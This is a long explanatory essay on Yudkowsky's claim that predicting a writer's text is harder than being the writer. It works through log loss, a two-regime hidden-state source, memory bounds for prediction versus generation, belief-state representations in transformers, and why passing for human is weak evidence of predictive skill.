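# Why predicting a writer can be harder than being that writer

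## The claim that predicting a writer is harder than being one

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Developers train one by running an enormous amount of text through it, most of it by human authors, and adjusting it to put more probability on what those authors wrote. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude all begin this way. In April 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of artificial intelligence for two decades, argued that predicting what a person will write is harder than being that person and writing it, though many people have supposed that a model trained on human writing can at best copy its authors. The first serious reply came within the hour, and much of the disagreement since then has been about exactly which two things he was comparing.

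### Tokens, log loss and sampling

Models handle text in tokens. A token is usually a word or part of a word, and each model has a fixed list of them, commonly tens of thousands long. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) illustrates next-token prediction with the unfinished sentence "The Earth revolves around the ...", where an effective model gives "sun" a high probability and unrelated words much lower ones. In symbols, the model has the tokens $x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_t$ in front of it and must estimate

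$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

for every token on the list. What comes out is a long row of numbers that add up to one.

Developers score that row against the single token that the author wrote. If the model gave that token probability $p$, its log loss is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, and lower is better. The loss is 0 bits for a probability of 1, 1 bit for one half, and 2 bits for one quarter. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their losses add, and the loss for a whole book is the sum over its tokens.

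Suppose a speaker makes up a word that counts as one token. A predictor that gave the word a 20% probability has a loss of $\log_2 5$, about 2.3 bits. A predictor that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of $\log_2 50{,}000$, about 15.6 bits. The difference of 13.3 bits is equivalent to halving the number of candidates a little over thirteen times, and each halving must come from something the predictor has learned about this speaker or about how people invent words.

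Log loss also penalizes false confidence. Suppose a source emits A 70% of the time and B otherwise, with no pattern. A predictor that gives A a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.88 bits per symbol. The average rises to 1 bit if it states 50%, and to 1.10 if it states 90%, because the loss is then large whenever B appears. Stating the true probability gives the lowest loss, and no predictor can get below 0.88 without learning more about the source. How low the loss can go on a given text therefore depends on how much a predictor can find out about whatever produced the text. Bits also measure storage space, and *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) cites Delétang and colleagues for the reading of next-token modelling as compression, in which a better predictor gives a shorter file.

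The same row of numbers can also be used to generate text. In this process, called sampling, a program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, computes a new row, and draws again. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) formally describes how repeated next-token prediction gives any model its own probability distribution over whole sequences, which can be judged by its total variation distance from the true distribution. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. Ordinary training instead scores one prediction at each step, on text that somebody else wrote, and does not compare distributions over whole sequences.

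A model with this training and no other is a base model, and it can be strange to talk to. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* describes how a writer there asked a small base model running on a laptop who was president in 1880. The model produced made-up prose in the style of a history textbook, ending with somebody's election to Congress in 1887. On the web, such a phrase is probably followed by more text about the man, so the model produced more text about a man. Companies turn base models into assistants with a later stage of training, called post-training, but Yudkowsky's argument is about the earlier stage.

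### The post and the belief it answered

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of all the text on the Internet. (GPT is OpenAI's name for its series of language models, but the post uses it for all models of that kind.) He argues that the difficulty of this job does not stop at human intelligence, or even at the intelligence of the smartest person who ever wrote anything online.

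People did hold the belief he was attacking. He later described it as the idea that systems trained only to imitate human text have no reason to pick up abilities that humans lack. A commenter under the post reported conversations with skilled Google engineers who thought that even very large networks would have to level off, "since the internet itself is human-level intelligence". *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a slightly earlier post by someone who had heard the idea at a housewarming party, gives the strongest version of the argument. A model could do its whole job by modelling the people who typed the text. Nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so it appears nowhere online, and no model needs it to predict what is online. The same goes for proofs that no mathematician has found. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, from mid-2026,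 still treats this as a common argument, and its author admits having been confused about it for a long time.

One answer is that much of what people write is determined by the world around them. If the web holds many games between two copies of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, then a model can lower its loss on those games by playing chess at Stockfish's level, no matter who posted them. Yudkowsky credits Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, with a short version of this argument, in which text is a shadow cast by whatever caused it, and a system that gets good at predicting the shadow has had to learn about the causes. Newspapers report events that no reader could have predicted, and some pages show hashes next to the text they encode, or large numbers next to their prime factors. These pairs are easy to generate and practically impossible to predict. A comment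 under the earlier post makes a more modest point. Experts specialise, so a system that matched each of them only in their own field would already outdo any one person.

Someone who believes in the ceiling could accept that some unusual parts of the web contain superhuman material. They could still argue that predicting ordinary sentences by ordinary people takes no superhuman ability. So the more interesting half of Yudkowsky's post is about someone simply writing, with no laboratory or chess engine involved.

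Yudkowsky argues that training teaches a model to put probability on the particular errors people make, not to be error-prone in the way people are. Someone who habitually misspells a word just misspells it, but a predictor has to have learned the habit, and it does better still if it can tell when the habit will show. He then imagines the predictor as an actress playing that person, who guesses which mistakes the character would make and makes them on stage. If she guesses well, she makes as many mistakes as the character, but that doesn't show she is equally muddled. Mistakes in a base model's output may therefore reflect either the model's limits or its prediction of the character's mistakes, and testers can't tell which from the output alone.

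Prediction can also be harder because a model has a fixed and fairly small number of computing steps for each token (Yudkowsky says 200, "or however many layers it's got"), while much of the text online took people hours or days to write. His example is a rap battle that took its author an hour to write and that the model must predict line by line.

He calls his next example perhaps the simplest. Somebody tells you to make up random words, and you say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". He then imagines a mind that hears the first three words, has perhaps read your entire social media history, and puts 20% on "mongo". He adds that he is not claiming GPTs have reached this level. Making up the words was easy for you because they didn't have to match anything, and "tungo" would have been just as good as "mongo". The predictor has to match the word you said. Putting 20% on it gives the 2.3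 bits from the arithmetic above, against 15.6 for blind guessing.

Some of the thirteen halvings are easy, because invented words tend to be pronounceable and to resemble the invented words just before them. Nobody knows whether anything in a person's past narrows the field further, down to one chance in five, so it is unclear how much the example shows. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher who replied at length, said a mind that could narrow it that far belongs in philosophical experiments. But the argument only needs some halvings beyond the easy ones to exist, and they plainly do for a person choosing words in ordinary prose, with a subject, a mood and favourite phrases.

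Yudkowsky uses the flint handaxe to answer the objection that a predictor need only be a general mimic of humans, with a small extra part that works out which human to mimic, and can then say "mongo" as you did. He thinks working out who is talking in that much detail is noticeably harder mental work than saying the word. People who predict how a handaxe will chip also don't do it by combining a general ability to behave like flint with a knack for picking the right stone. The comparison is imperfect, because people have no flint in their heads, but a person predicting another person has a similar mind of their own to try things out on. A model that has learned from people's writing may have something similar. In his reply, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, raised the question this leaves open, which is whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a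 person would say or by predicting it.

Yudkowsky concludes that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being a person, and he calls this "naked mathematical truth". His post ends with the line "GPTs are not Imitators, nor Simulators, but Predictors."

### Four tasks

That conclusion is hard to argue about partly because people use the words "writing", "imitating" and "predicting" for four different tasks, and what counts as failure differs for each.

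| Task | What counts as success | In the case of "mongo" |
|---|---|---|
| Writing one's own text | Putting down words; there is nothing to match | "Mongo" and "tungo" are equally good |
| Producing text that passes for human | A judge cannot tell it from a person's | Any plausible nonsense word will do |
| Continuing someone else's text with the right frequencies | Over many runs, each continuation turns up as often as it would among real writers who had got this far | "Mongo" must come up as often as such speakers would say it |
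| Stating probabilities for someone else's next token | High probability, in advance, on the token that really came | "Mongo" needs a number before anyone says it |

Yudkowsky's claim that predicting a writer is harder than being one compares the last row of the table with the first, which is the widest gap in the table. Log loss belongs in the last row, where a system with ordinary human ability still has a great deal to learn. The actress belongs in the third row. The belief in a ceiling is appealing when the task is thought of as passing for human, because a system as able as a person would then have nothing left to learn.

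A writer has information that anyone predicting the writer lacks. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives the example of friends in a bar. A predictor that uses only the last few words may miss that the scene is set in a bar, and then "three course menu" is a reasonable continuation. Knowing the setting makes "beer" and "wine" more likely. The paper treats each document as having a hidden context that shifts the probability of every later word. The author of the scene already knows where the friends are sitting. A writer's private state is whatever the writer has in mind or in view that the text so far does not show, and the predictor's belief is the probabilities it assigns to the possible private states.

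Suppose the words so far leave a predictor 70% sure that the scene is a bar and 30% sure that it is a restaurant, and that "beer" would come next 40% of the time in the bar and 5% in the restaurant. The predictor's best probability for "beer" is then 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 29.5%. If the scene is a bar and the next word is "beer", the predictor's loss is 1.76 bits. Someone who knew the scene was a bar, as the writer does, would have given "beer" 40%, for a loss of 1.32 bits. The predictor's loss on this word is 0.44 bits higher because it doesn't know the scene.

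Sampling turns stated probabilities into continuations of a text with almost no extra work, but the reverse takes much more. Someone who could only produce continuations would have to run thousands of them and count, and a word with one chance in ten thousand would appear, on average, once in ten thousand runs. A writer has even less to go on, having produced one continuation from one private state, usually without any idea of the odds. Generation can also be the harder task, however. *Recursive memory for prediction and generation* (Feng and Meng, 2026) proves that for some simple random sources, a machine whose memory depends only on the symbols it has emitted needs more of that memory to generate a long future accurately than to answer questions about the same future, because small errors accumulate as it feeds its own output back in.

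### What "harder" means

The claim that predicting text is harder than being a human can mean that a model at human level could still lower its loss by becoming more capable, so human ability is not a natural stopping point for training. In the comments under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, someone wrote that the task is harder than being as good at it as a human is, so there is no guarantee that a system optimised on it will stop at human competence. The commenter added that this is true of practically any task, including chess and computing digits of pi, though many people get this point wrong. Yudkowsky answered, "I affirm this as my intended reading."

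The sentence can also be read as ranking two tasks in the abstract, with predicting text harder than whatever human beings do. Kulveit read it this way and objected that brains are predictors too, since they predict sensory input, and that doing so perfectly would be just as endless a task. Yudkowsky replied that the ranking was "just false" and that he had not thought his post said otherwise. Kulveit's reading is understandable, because "naked mathematical truth" is an odd phrase for a remark about when training stops rewarding improvement, and someone who hasn't read the thread will probably read the sentence as a ranking.

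I think Yudkowsky is right on the reading he affirmed. Every writer has a private state, so a sharper reader could predict the text with lower loss, and nothing limits that improvement to human levels of sharpness. But the claim is modest, as the comparison with digits of pi shows. It defeats the argument that a model *must* stop at the level of the people who wrote its training text, and leaves open how far a given model will go. The housewarming post does not claim that a model can in fact learn superhuman chess, only that "humans wrote all the text" is no reason why it can't.

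Christiano used a game to show that the difficulty of a task can tell you almost nothing about a system trained on it. In his version of rock-paper-scissors, you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is far harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. Yet a system trained on it that wins a third of the time has only learned to guess. He thought "harder than being a human" was similarly uninformative while real models were far from perfect prediction, although he agreed that in the limit they would become much smarter than people.

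A 2024 reviewer on LessWrong, the forum that hosts the post, objected instead that its title claims more than its text argues. The reviewer called this a "motte-and-bailey", which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a safer one when challenged. The bold claim is that GPTs *are* predictors, and neither imitators nor simulators (a simulator, in the essay that popularized the term, is a model that can play any number of characters without being any of them). The safe claim is that GPTs are trained on a prediction task. Every example in the post supports the safe claim, but none is evidence from inside a trained model, and the reviewer considered the bold claim still open to debate. Scott Alexander later drew the same distinction in the title of his essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*.

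The reviewer also questioned the step just before the last line, where Yudkowsky argues that because the task is different from being a human and harder, it would be surprising if GPTs thought as humans do. A different task might well produce different thinking, but it is less clear what the difficulty adds. Being a human does not top out at human intelligence either, since smarter people are better at it. I think both objections hold, but neither undermines the case against the ceiling. The reviewer preferred the housewarming post because it makes that case without the extra claims.

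The reviewer added that the question no longer mattered in practice by then, because companies were also using synthetic data and post-training models on human ratings. That is a fair point, but developers still start with next-token prediction on human text, and the Google engineers based their ceiling on that stage.

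## A two-state random source: what the writer remembers and what the predictor must remember

The simplest writer with a private state has only two possible states. Feng and Meng use one as their running example, an alarm that outputs a 1 when it sounds and a 0 when it doesn't. How often it sounds depends on its operating regime, which outsiders can't see. Each symbol is a 1 with probability 9/10 in the busy regime and 1/10 in the quiet regime. After each symbol, the regime switches with probability 1/5 and otherwise stays the same.

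A machine that produces this stream has to store one bit, the current regime, and needs some random numbers. It doesn't use its earlier output. A predictor sees only the 1s and 0s, so even if it already knows every probability in the last paragraph, it still has to infer the current regime. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this inference from learning how the source works.

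### Updating the belief

The predictor's belief is a single number here, the probability $b$ that the next symbol will come from the busy regime. Before any symbols arrive, $b$ is 0.5. The predictor's probability for a 1 averages over the two regimes:

$$P(1) = 0.9b + 0.1(1-b) = 0.1 + 0.8b$$

If a 1 then arrives, Bayes' rule gives the probability $b'$ that the busy regime produced it, which is the busy regime's share of $P(1)$:

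$$b' = \frac{0.9b}{0.1 + 0.8b}$$

But the regime may have switched since, so the belief about the next symbol is

$$b_{\text{new}} = 0.8b' + 0.2(1-b') = 0.2 + 0.6b'$$

Starting from 0.5, a first 1 makes the busy regime 90% likely to have produced it. Allowing for a switch brings that down to 74%, and the chance of another 1 is then 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.74, or 0.692. A second 1 raises the belief to 0.777 and the chance of a third to 0.722. (After a 0, the middle step becomes $b' = 0.1b/(0.9 - 0.8b)$ and the rest is the same.)

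| Symbols so far | Belief in the busy regime | Probability that a 1 comes next |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.692 |
| 11 | 0.777 | 0.722 |
| 111 | 0.782 | 0.725 |
| 10 | 0.344 | 0.375 |
| 110 | 0.368 | 0.394 |
| 010 | 0.305 | 0.344 |

A longer run of 1s hardly changes the probability of another 1, which never rises above 72.6% because the regime could always have switched after the last symbol. The last two symbols aren't enough for the predictor either. The histories in the final two rows both end in 10, but they lead to different probabilities because of the symbol before that.

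The same procedure works for a source with any number of states. Write the belief as a row of probabilities $\eta$, one per state, and for each symbol $x$ let $T^{(x)}$ be the table of chances that the source writes $x$ while moving from one state to another. On seeing $x$, the predictor computes

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator just rescales the new row to add up to one. It is also the probability that the predictor had given to $x$. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) uses the same rule for agents that receive messages as well as send them, with a separate table for each message that might come in, which is closer to the position of someone predicting one side of a conversation.

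### What the hidden regime costs

After a single 1, the predictor's expected log loss on the next symbol is 0.692 × log₂(1/0.692) + 0.308 × log₂(1/0.308), or 0.89 bits. Someone who could see the regime would put 90% on the likelier symbol and expect a loss of 0.47 bits. Knowing the regime therefore reduces the expected loss on this symbol by 0.42 bits.

Watching for longer hardly closes the gap. Averaged over everything the source might write, the loss is 1 bit with no history, 0.891 after one symbol and 0.884 after two. However long the history, it can't go below 0.879, the average loss of a predictor that has the latest symbol and is also told which regime produced the symbol before it. Earlier history can't help that predictor, because the source's past affects its future only through the regime, so a predictor without the extra information can't do better.

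A perfect predictor gains about 0.12 bits per symbol from the text, but would gain 0.53 from seeing the regime. The text doesn't contain the rest of that information, so no predictor could recover it, however intelligent.

Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, warn that it is easy to misuse a simple formula for how unpredictable a source is. The formula averages the uncertainty in each of the source's states, and it is correct only if an observer who knows the current state can always tell from the next symbol which state follows. The alarm doesn't meet this condition, because its regime switches out of sight. The formula gives 0.47 bits for the alarm, which is the loss of someone who can see the regime, but the true figure is nearly twice as high.

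### Two states to write, infinitely many to predict

The predictor could store the whole history, but it only needs the belief, since two histories that lead to the same belief lead to the same probabilities for everything that follows. For the alarm, this doesn't reduce the number of cases the predictor must distinguish, because no two histories produce the same belief. After a 1 the belief lies between 0.629 and 0.782, and after a 0 it lies between 0.218 and 0.371. Each of these ranges splits in two in the same way according to the symbol before, and so on back through the history. After ten symbols, the predictor can be in any of 1,024 different states. With no limit on the length of the history, the possible beliefs form something like a Cantor set, which is the set of points left after removing the middle of a line, then the middle of each remaining piece, and so on forever.

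Jurgens and Crutchfield show that predicting a source with a few hidden states typically requires uncountably many predictive states, a result they trace to David Blackwell's work in the 1950s. In one of their examples, also with two hidden states, the predictor's beliefs form an exact Cantor set. Perfect prediction takes infinite memory in such cases, so they measure how quickly the required memory grows as the predictor tracks its belief more finely.

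If every symbol revealed the writer's next state, the predictor would need to remember no more than the writer does. With the alarm, no history makes the predictor more than 78.2% sure which state will produce the next symbol.

### The fox and the mouse

Predicting a source can also take more memory than generating it when the output fully reveals the source's state. In *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017) ask whether a mouse could run a path that takes less memory to produce than a fox needs to predict it. They study streams of 0s and 1s in which each symbol depends only on the one before. If each symbol differs from the last with probability 0.45, a perfect predictor has to remember the last symbol, because it should assign a 55% probability to a repeat. The two symbols are equally common, so this takes exactly one bit of memory.

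A writer can produce this stream with less memory than a predictor needs. Wolfgang Löhr proposed a generator that chooses, right after writing a symbol, how it will produce the next one. It copies the symbol it has just written 10% of the time and tosses a fair coin the other 90%. Half of the tosses land on the other symbol, which gives the required 45% chance of a change. When the next symbol will come from a coin toss, the generator doesn't need to store the last one. It spends 90% of its time in this state and 5% in each of the two copying states, so it needs 0.57 bits of memory on average. Ruebeck and colleagues found that the best generator has only two states and needs 0.44 bits for this stream.

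These figures are averages. A single machine with three possible states takes up at least as much room as one with two, so the saving exists only if you store the states of many such machines together and compress them. On average the predictor still needs more memory than the writer, and the gap is largest when the stream is close to pure noise. At exactly 50% the predictor has nothing to remember and the gap disappears.

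In the 45% stream, the predictor's one bit of memory reduces its log loss by only 0.007 bits per symbol. A predictor that forgets the last symbol and always predicts 50% has a loss of 1 bit per symbol, against 0.993 for the perfect one. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) proves that lumping together pasts with different next-token odds always increases log loss, by the average penalty for using the blended odds in place of the true ones.

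### When generating costs more

Since tiny improvements account for so much of the memory, an approximate predictor may need much less. Feng and Meng let the predictor round its belief after every symbol. For the alarm, 29 states (five bits) are enough to give the probability of any future event to within about 10% of the right value, no matter how far ahead it is.

Rounding does so little harm because old errors fade. Suppose one predictor starts at the even belief of 0.5 and another starts, wrongly, at 0.74. If both see a 1, they move to 0.740 and 0.777, and after a second 1 they move to 0.777 and 0.782. Their beliefs converge because both see the same evidence and the chance of a switch keeps pulling each belief towards the middle. In log-odds, the scale on which evidence adds up, each symbol shrinks the disagreement to at most 60% of its previous size. A rounding error is therefore nearly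 gone after ten symbols, and the total error from rounding at every step never exceeds two and a half times the largest single rounding error.

Suppose the machine now writes the alarm's future itself by sampling, updating its belief on each symbol it draws. The probability it gives each symbol is slightly wrong, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these. If the machine overstates each symbol's chance by a tenth of one per cent, then after 10,000 symbols it overstates the chance of the text by a factor of about 22,000. Errors in the belief still fade, but each step multiplies a new error into the product. A machine that only answers questions avoids this because it uses its rounded belief once, to weight the two regimes, and computes the rest from the source's exact rules.

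Feng and Meng built machines that keep the probability of every possible text within about 10%, using 257 states for texts of 100 symbols and 3,139 for texts of 10,000. Smaller machines may exist, as Feng and Meng prove only that at least 6 and 11 states are necessary for these lengths. But they also prove that the requirement keeps growing with the logarithm of the length, so no fixed number of states is enough for texts of every length.

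This doesn't contradict Ruebeck and colleagues, who point out that generating never needs more memory than predicting, because any perfect predictor can also generate. Their result concerns perfect machines, and it allows the generator to have a hidden state that its output doesn't reveal. The machine that needs more memory in Feng and Meng is approximate, and its state must be determined by its starting point and the symbols it has written. Those symbols don't determine the regime, so the machine's state can't simply be "busy". It has to store a probability of being in the busy regime, round it, and use it again for every symbol.

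Without that restriction, the machine doesn't need the extra memory. When it starts writing, it can use its approximate belief once to draw a regime at random, then behave exactly like the original alarm, switching regimes in private. This takes 31 states at any length, 29 for watching and two for writing. Continuing as the writer therefore takes only two states, but the machine must first estimate which regime the writer is in. Anyone who continues another's text with the right frequencies must make the same inference.

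The predictor also doesn't need the extra memory if the error allowance applies to each symbol instead of the whole text. Developers usually report log loss per symbol, so a model can have a good average loss and still assign badly wrong probabilities to long texts. The result matters most for language models that compress their whole past into a fixed-size state. Most current models are transformers, which keep a cache of intermediate results that grows with every token. This cache counts as memory, so the bound barely constrains them.

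### Memory and intelligence

The predictor needs infinitely many states and the writer only two, but this difference is little evidence that predicting takes more intelligence than writing. The belief update is three lines of arithmetic that a spreadsheet could do, and nearly all of the predictor's states only distinguish beliefs that are almost identical.

A count of memory also leaves out computation. Feng and Meng count only what a machine keeps between symbols, and they allow it any amount of temporary calculation. On web pages that show a large number next to its prime factors, the writer has to store the factors and the predictor only the number. These take about the same memory, so the count doesn't reflect how hard it is to predict the factors.

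The alarm supports a narrower claim, that a predictor has to estimate the writer's private state even when it knows every rule the writer follows. How much intelligence this takes depends on how many private states are possible and how hard it is to work out what the writer would write in each. The alarm has only two regimes, and the output of each is easy to work out, so a small program reaches the best possible loss. The alarm therefore doesn't help show that predicting people takes more than human intelligence. It does show that a copy of the writer's mechanism isn't all a predictor needs, since a predictor with a perfect copy of the alarm still has to find out which regime the real one is in.

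### Beliefs inside transformers

A transformer could, in principle, calculate each probability afresh from the earlier text, without storing a belief. Shai and colleagues tested what trained transformers do. They generated sequences from a source with three hidden states and three symbols, and trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol. For every possible input, they used the update formula to calculate the ideal belief. They then fitted a linear formula to predict that belief from the residual stream, which is the list of numbers (64 in this network) that a transformer carries from layer to layer at each position.

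The ideal beliefs for this source form a fractal inside a triangle, and the fitted points reproduced it closely. The fractal emerged gradually over training. A formula fitted on 20% of the data still worked on the other 80%, and when the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the middle of the triangle, so the fitting procedure alone did not produce the fractal.

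However, a network that held only its next-token probabilities, which it needs to do its job, would also pass the test in this first experiment. This is because a linear formula converts beliefs into next-token probabilities and back again for sources of this family, as Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. The same is true of the alarm, whose probability of a 1 is 0.1 + 0.8$b$.

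The second experiment by Shai and colleagues is better evidence. Its source repeatedly writes two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, with nothing to mark where each group of three begins. A predictor has 36 possible beliefs, and many of them give the same odds for the next symbol but different odds for later ones. The researchers measured the distances between the network's representations of these beliefs. Distances between the true beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in these distances, while distances between next-token probabilities accounted for only 31%. The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers analyzed all the layers together.

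Training scores only the next token, but a distinction that doesn't affect the next prediction can matter three symbols later, and a network that has discarded it will then have a higher loss. This reasoning is conclusive for a network that must pass everything through a fixed state. For a transformer, which can reread earlier symbols, Shai and colleagues treat it as a motivation for the hypothesis. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit task perfectly without storing the beliefs in this linear form. Ordinary training evidently tends to find the linear form, even though the task doesn't require it.

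Those results came from tiny networks trained on nothing else. Balcells and colleagues took six ordinary language models, among them versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and without retraining them gave them prompts of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden-state sources. Most of the sources were newly designed and so unlikely to be in the models' training data. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. From that point a linear formula could recover the ideal belief from the activations, with a best fit between 0.83 and 0.99 (where 1 is perfect) for every pairing of model and source. Three families of source made it possible to test whether the activations contained more about the belief than next-token probabilities could account for. They did in two families, and the result was mixed in the third.

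The researchers then replaced the part of the activations that encoded the belief with the values for a different belief, over the last ten positions, and the model's predictions moved to match the new belief. Putting in a random belief didn't have this effect. This is stronger evidence that the model uses the belief than a good fit is, because a formula can extract information that a network never uses.

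The models were still far from ideal predictors. For most sources, the final predictions of the main model, Qwen3.5-9B, were about as good as those of a rule that uses only the last three to five symbols. In most cases, the researchers could get better predictions from the intermediate activations than the model itself produced. They had also chosen the sources because they were fairly predictable and had distinctive patterns of belief. It remains unresolved whether the part of the belief that doesn't affect the next token influences the model's later predictions.

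Results on letters generated by a small random process may not carry over to prose. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) raises the objection that transformers may track beliefs in a toy language but not in a natural one. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) notes that the theory describes the ideal predictor and doesn't say whether, or how, a trained network will cope with sequences unlike those it has seen. Shai and colleagues found the beliefs in their networks but had not tested whether the networks compute them with anything like a Bayesian update. They expect that for natural language a full belief would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a language model could hold it only in compressed form, and they leave open which distinctions the compression would keep.

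## Passing for human text and assigning probabilities to it

A common reply to Yudkowsky is that a machine can write like a person without working out what any particular person was thinking. If a developer wants a page that nobody could tell from a human's, the machine can write on any subject, in any mood and with any spelling mistakes, as long as somebody might have written the result. The machine can make up the writer's private state instead of inferring it, which is why a ceiling at human ability can seem plausible.

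In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky accepts most of this but objects that developers train language models on a different task, next-token prediction. He contrasts it with a method in which making things up does work.

### Training against a judge

A generative adversarial network (GAN), a method best known for producing images, consists of two programs trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image or a piece of text. The discriminator receives one item at a time, some real and some from the generator, and estimates the probability that the item is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make its estimates more accurate, and adjusts the generator to raise the estimates its output receives. The generator never has to predict what comes next in somebody else's document.

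Yudkowsky says that GPTs have a much harder task than GANs, and web pages that print a hash followed by the message it encodes show why. A hash function turns any message into a fixed-length string and is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A GAN's generator can make up a message, compute its hash and print the hash first, and even a judge who checks the calculation will find nothing wrong. A next-token predictor reads the hash first and then has to assign probabilities to the message.

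Suppose the message is 128 random bits and the hash is 256 bits long. The message determines the hash, so the page contains only 128 bits of uncertainty. If the message came first, a predictor that could compute the hash function would have a total loss of 128 bits. With the hash first, a predictor that can't reverse the function can do no better than treat the hash as 256 random bits and the message as another 128, for a total loss of 384 bits.

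The two kinds of training do have the same ideal. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, point out that if a model can represent the true source exactly and has unlimited data, all the usual training methods lead to the same result. They come apart when the model falls short. With a perfect judge, GAN training is related to a measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence, although Theis and colleagues warn that in practice GANs may optimise something very different. Write $p$ for the real distribution, $q$ for the generator's and $m$ for the even mixture of the two. Then

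$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the extra log loss from predicting the first distribution with the second. Since $m$ gives every document at least half the probability that $p$ gives it, the first KL term can't exceed 1 bit. The same goes for the second, so the whole measure never exceeds 1 bit.

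Log loss has no such limit. Consider a generator that never produces one kind of document, which makes up 1% of the web, and is perfect on everything else. Its Jensen-Shannon divergence from the truth is 0.005 bits, but its log loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to documents that do occur. Theis and colleagues found the same contrast when they fitted a single bell-shaped distribution to data that falls into several clusters. Minimising the Jensen-Shannon divergence placed the distribution over one cluster, while minimising log loss stretched it over all of them, including the empty space in between.

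### A reciter and a mumbler

A hypothetical system has memorised 1,000 real essays and recites one at random when someone asks for text. A judge who reads one essay and hasn't seen the list can't tell it from a real one, because a person wrote it. Yet the system assigns every other essay a probability of zero. Theis and colleagues use the image version, a table of stored training pictures, to show that convincing samples don't guarantee a good log loss.

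The reciter is harder to catch when the judge sees fewer essays. After 38 essays, a judge is more likely than not to have seen the same one twice. With a million stored essays, a repeat would take about 1,200, and a person judging by eye would probably stop reading before then. Theis and colleagues note that a model can cover a tiny fraction of the plausible images without anyone noticing from its samples, because people can look at only so many. A judge who knew which essays were stored would catch the reciter almost at once, since any of those essays is far more likely to have come from the reciter than from anyone else.

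The second system has the opposite fault. For each document it picks a good language model 1% of the time and random noise the other 99%. So 99% of what it writes is gibberish, and the most careless judge would catch it. But the probability it gives to any document is at least one hundredth of what the good model gives, so

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{0.01p + 0.99q} \;\le\; \log_2 \frac{1}{p} + \log_2 100$$

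where $p$ is now the good model's probability for the document and $q$ is the noise's. The last term is 6.6 bits. On an essay of 1,000 tokens that comes to less than 0.007 bits per token, which hardly anyone would notice in a table of results. Theis and colleagues credit this argument to van den Oord and Dambre, and add that on small 32-by-32 pictures the gaps between models can run into the thousands, measured in nats (units of 1.44 bits), against 4.6 for the mixture's penalty.

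They also combine the two constructions. A model that follows some mediocre predictor 1% of the time and recites stored examples the rest of the time produces convincing samples at least 99% of the time, and its log loss is at most about 6.6 bits worse than the mediocre predictor's. Almost any model can be modified this way to pass for human to a judge who sees one document, with almost no increase in log loss. Passing is therefore very weak evidence of how well a system predicts.

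Nobody trains models like these, and among ordinary models the two abilities may well improve together. Theis and colleagues cite an experiment by Gerhard and colleagues in which image models with better log loss were also better at fooling human observers. But the images were small patches and all the models had been trained on log loss, so the correlation might not hold for models trained another way.

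### From probabilities to text and back

Sampling text from known probabilities takes little compute, but estimating the probabilities of a program that only writes text requires running it many times and counting how often each word comes next. If the program's true chance of writing "mongo" next is 20%, the typical error after $n$ runs is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 / n}$, which is one percentage point at $n$ = 1,600. Doing this for each token of a 1,000-token essay takes 1.6 million runs. For a word with a one in ten thousand chance, estimating the probability to within 10% of its true value takes about a million runs at a single position.

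All this assumes that the program starts from whatever text you give it. The reciter doesn't, and neither does a GAN generator that accepts only random numbers. You would have to wait for such a system to produce the opening by chance. If the opening is 20 tokens long and has a loss of 3 bits per token, this happens about once in a billion billion attempts, and you need it to happen 1,600 times.

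Researchers have had the same trouble with models that give no probabilities. They commonly drew samples from the model, treated the region around each one as probable, and scored the model by how close new data fell to the samples. Such scores can be badly misleading. On handwritten digits, Theis and colleagues found that a crude model, which summarises the data by a set of typical examples, scored 313 (higher is better), while samples from the true distribution scored 243. *Bounding the Test Log-Likelihood of Generative Models* (Bengio, Yao and Cho, 2013) introduces a better estimator of this kind, which on average gives a value no higher than the true one and becomes exact only as the number of samples goes to infinity.

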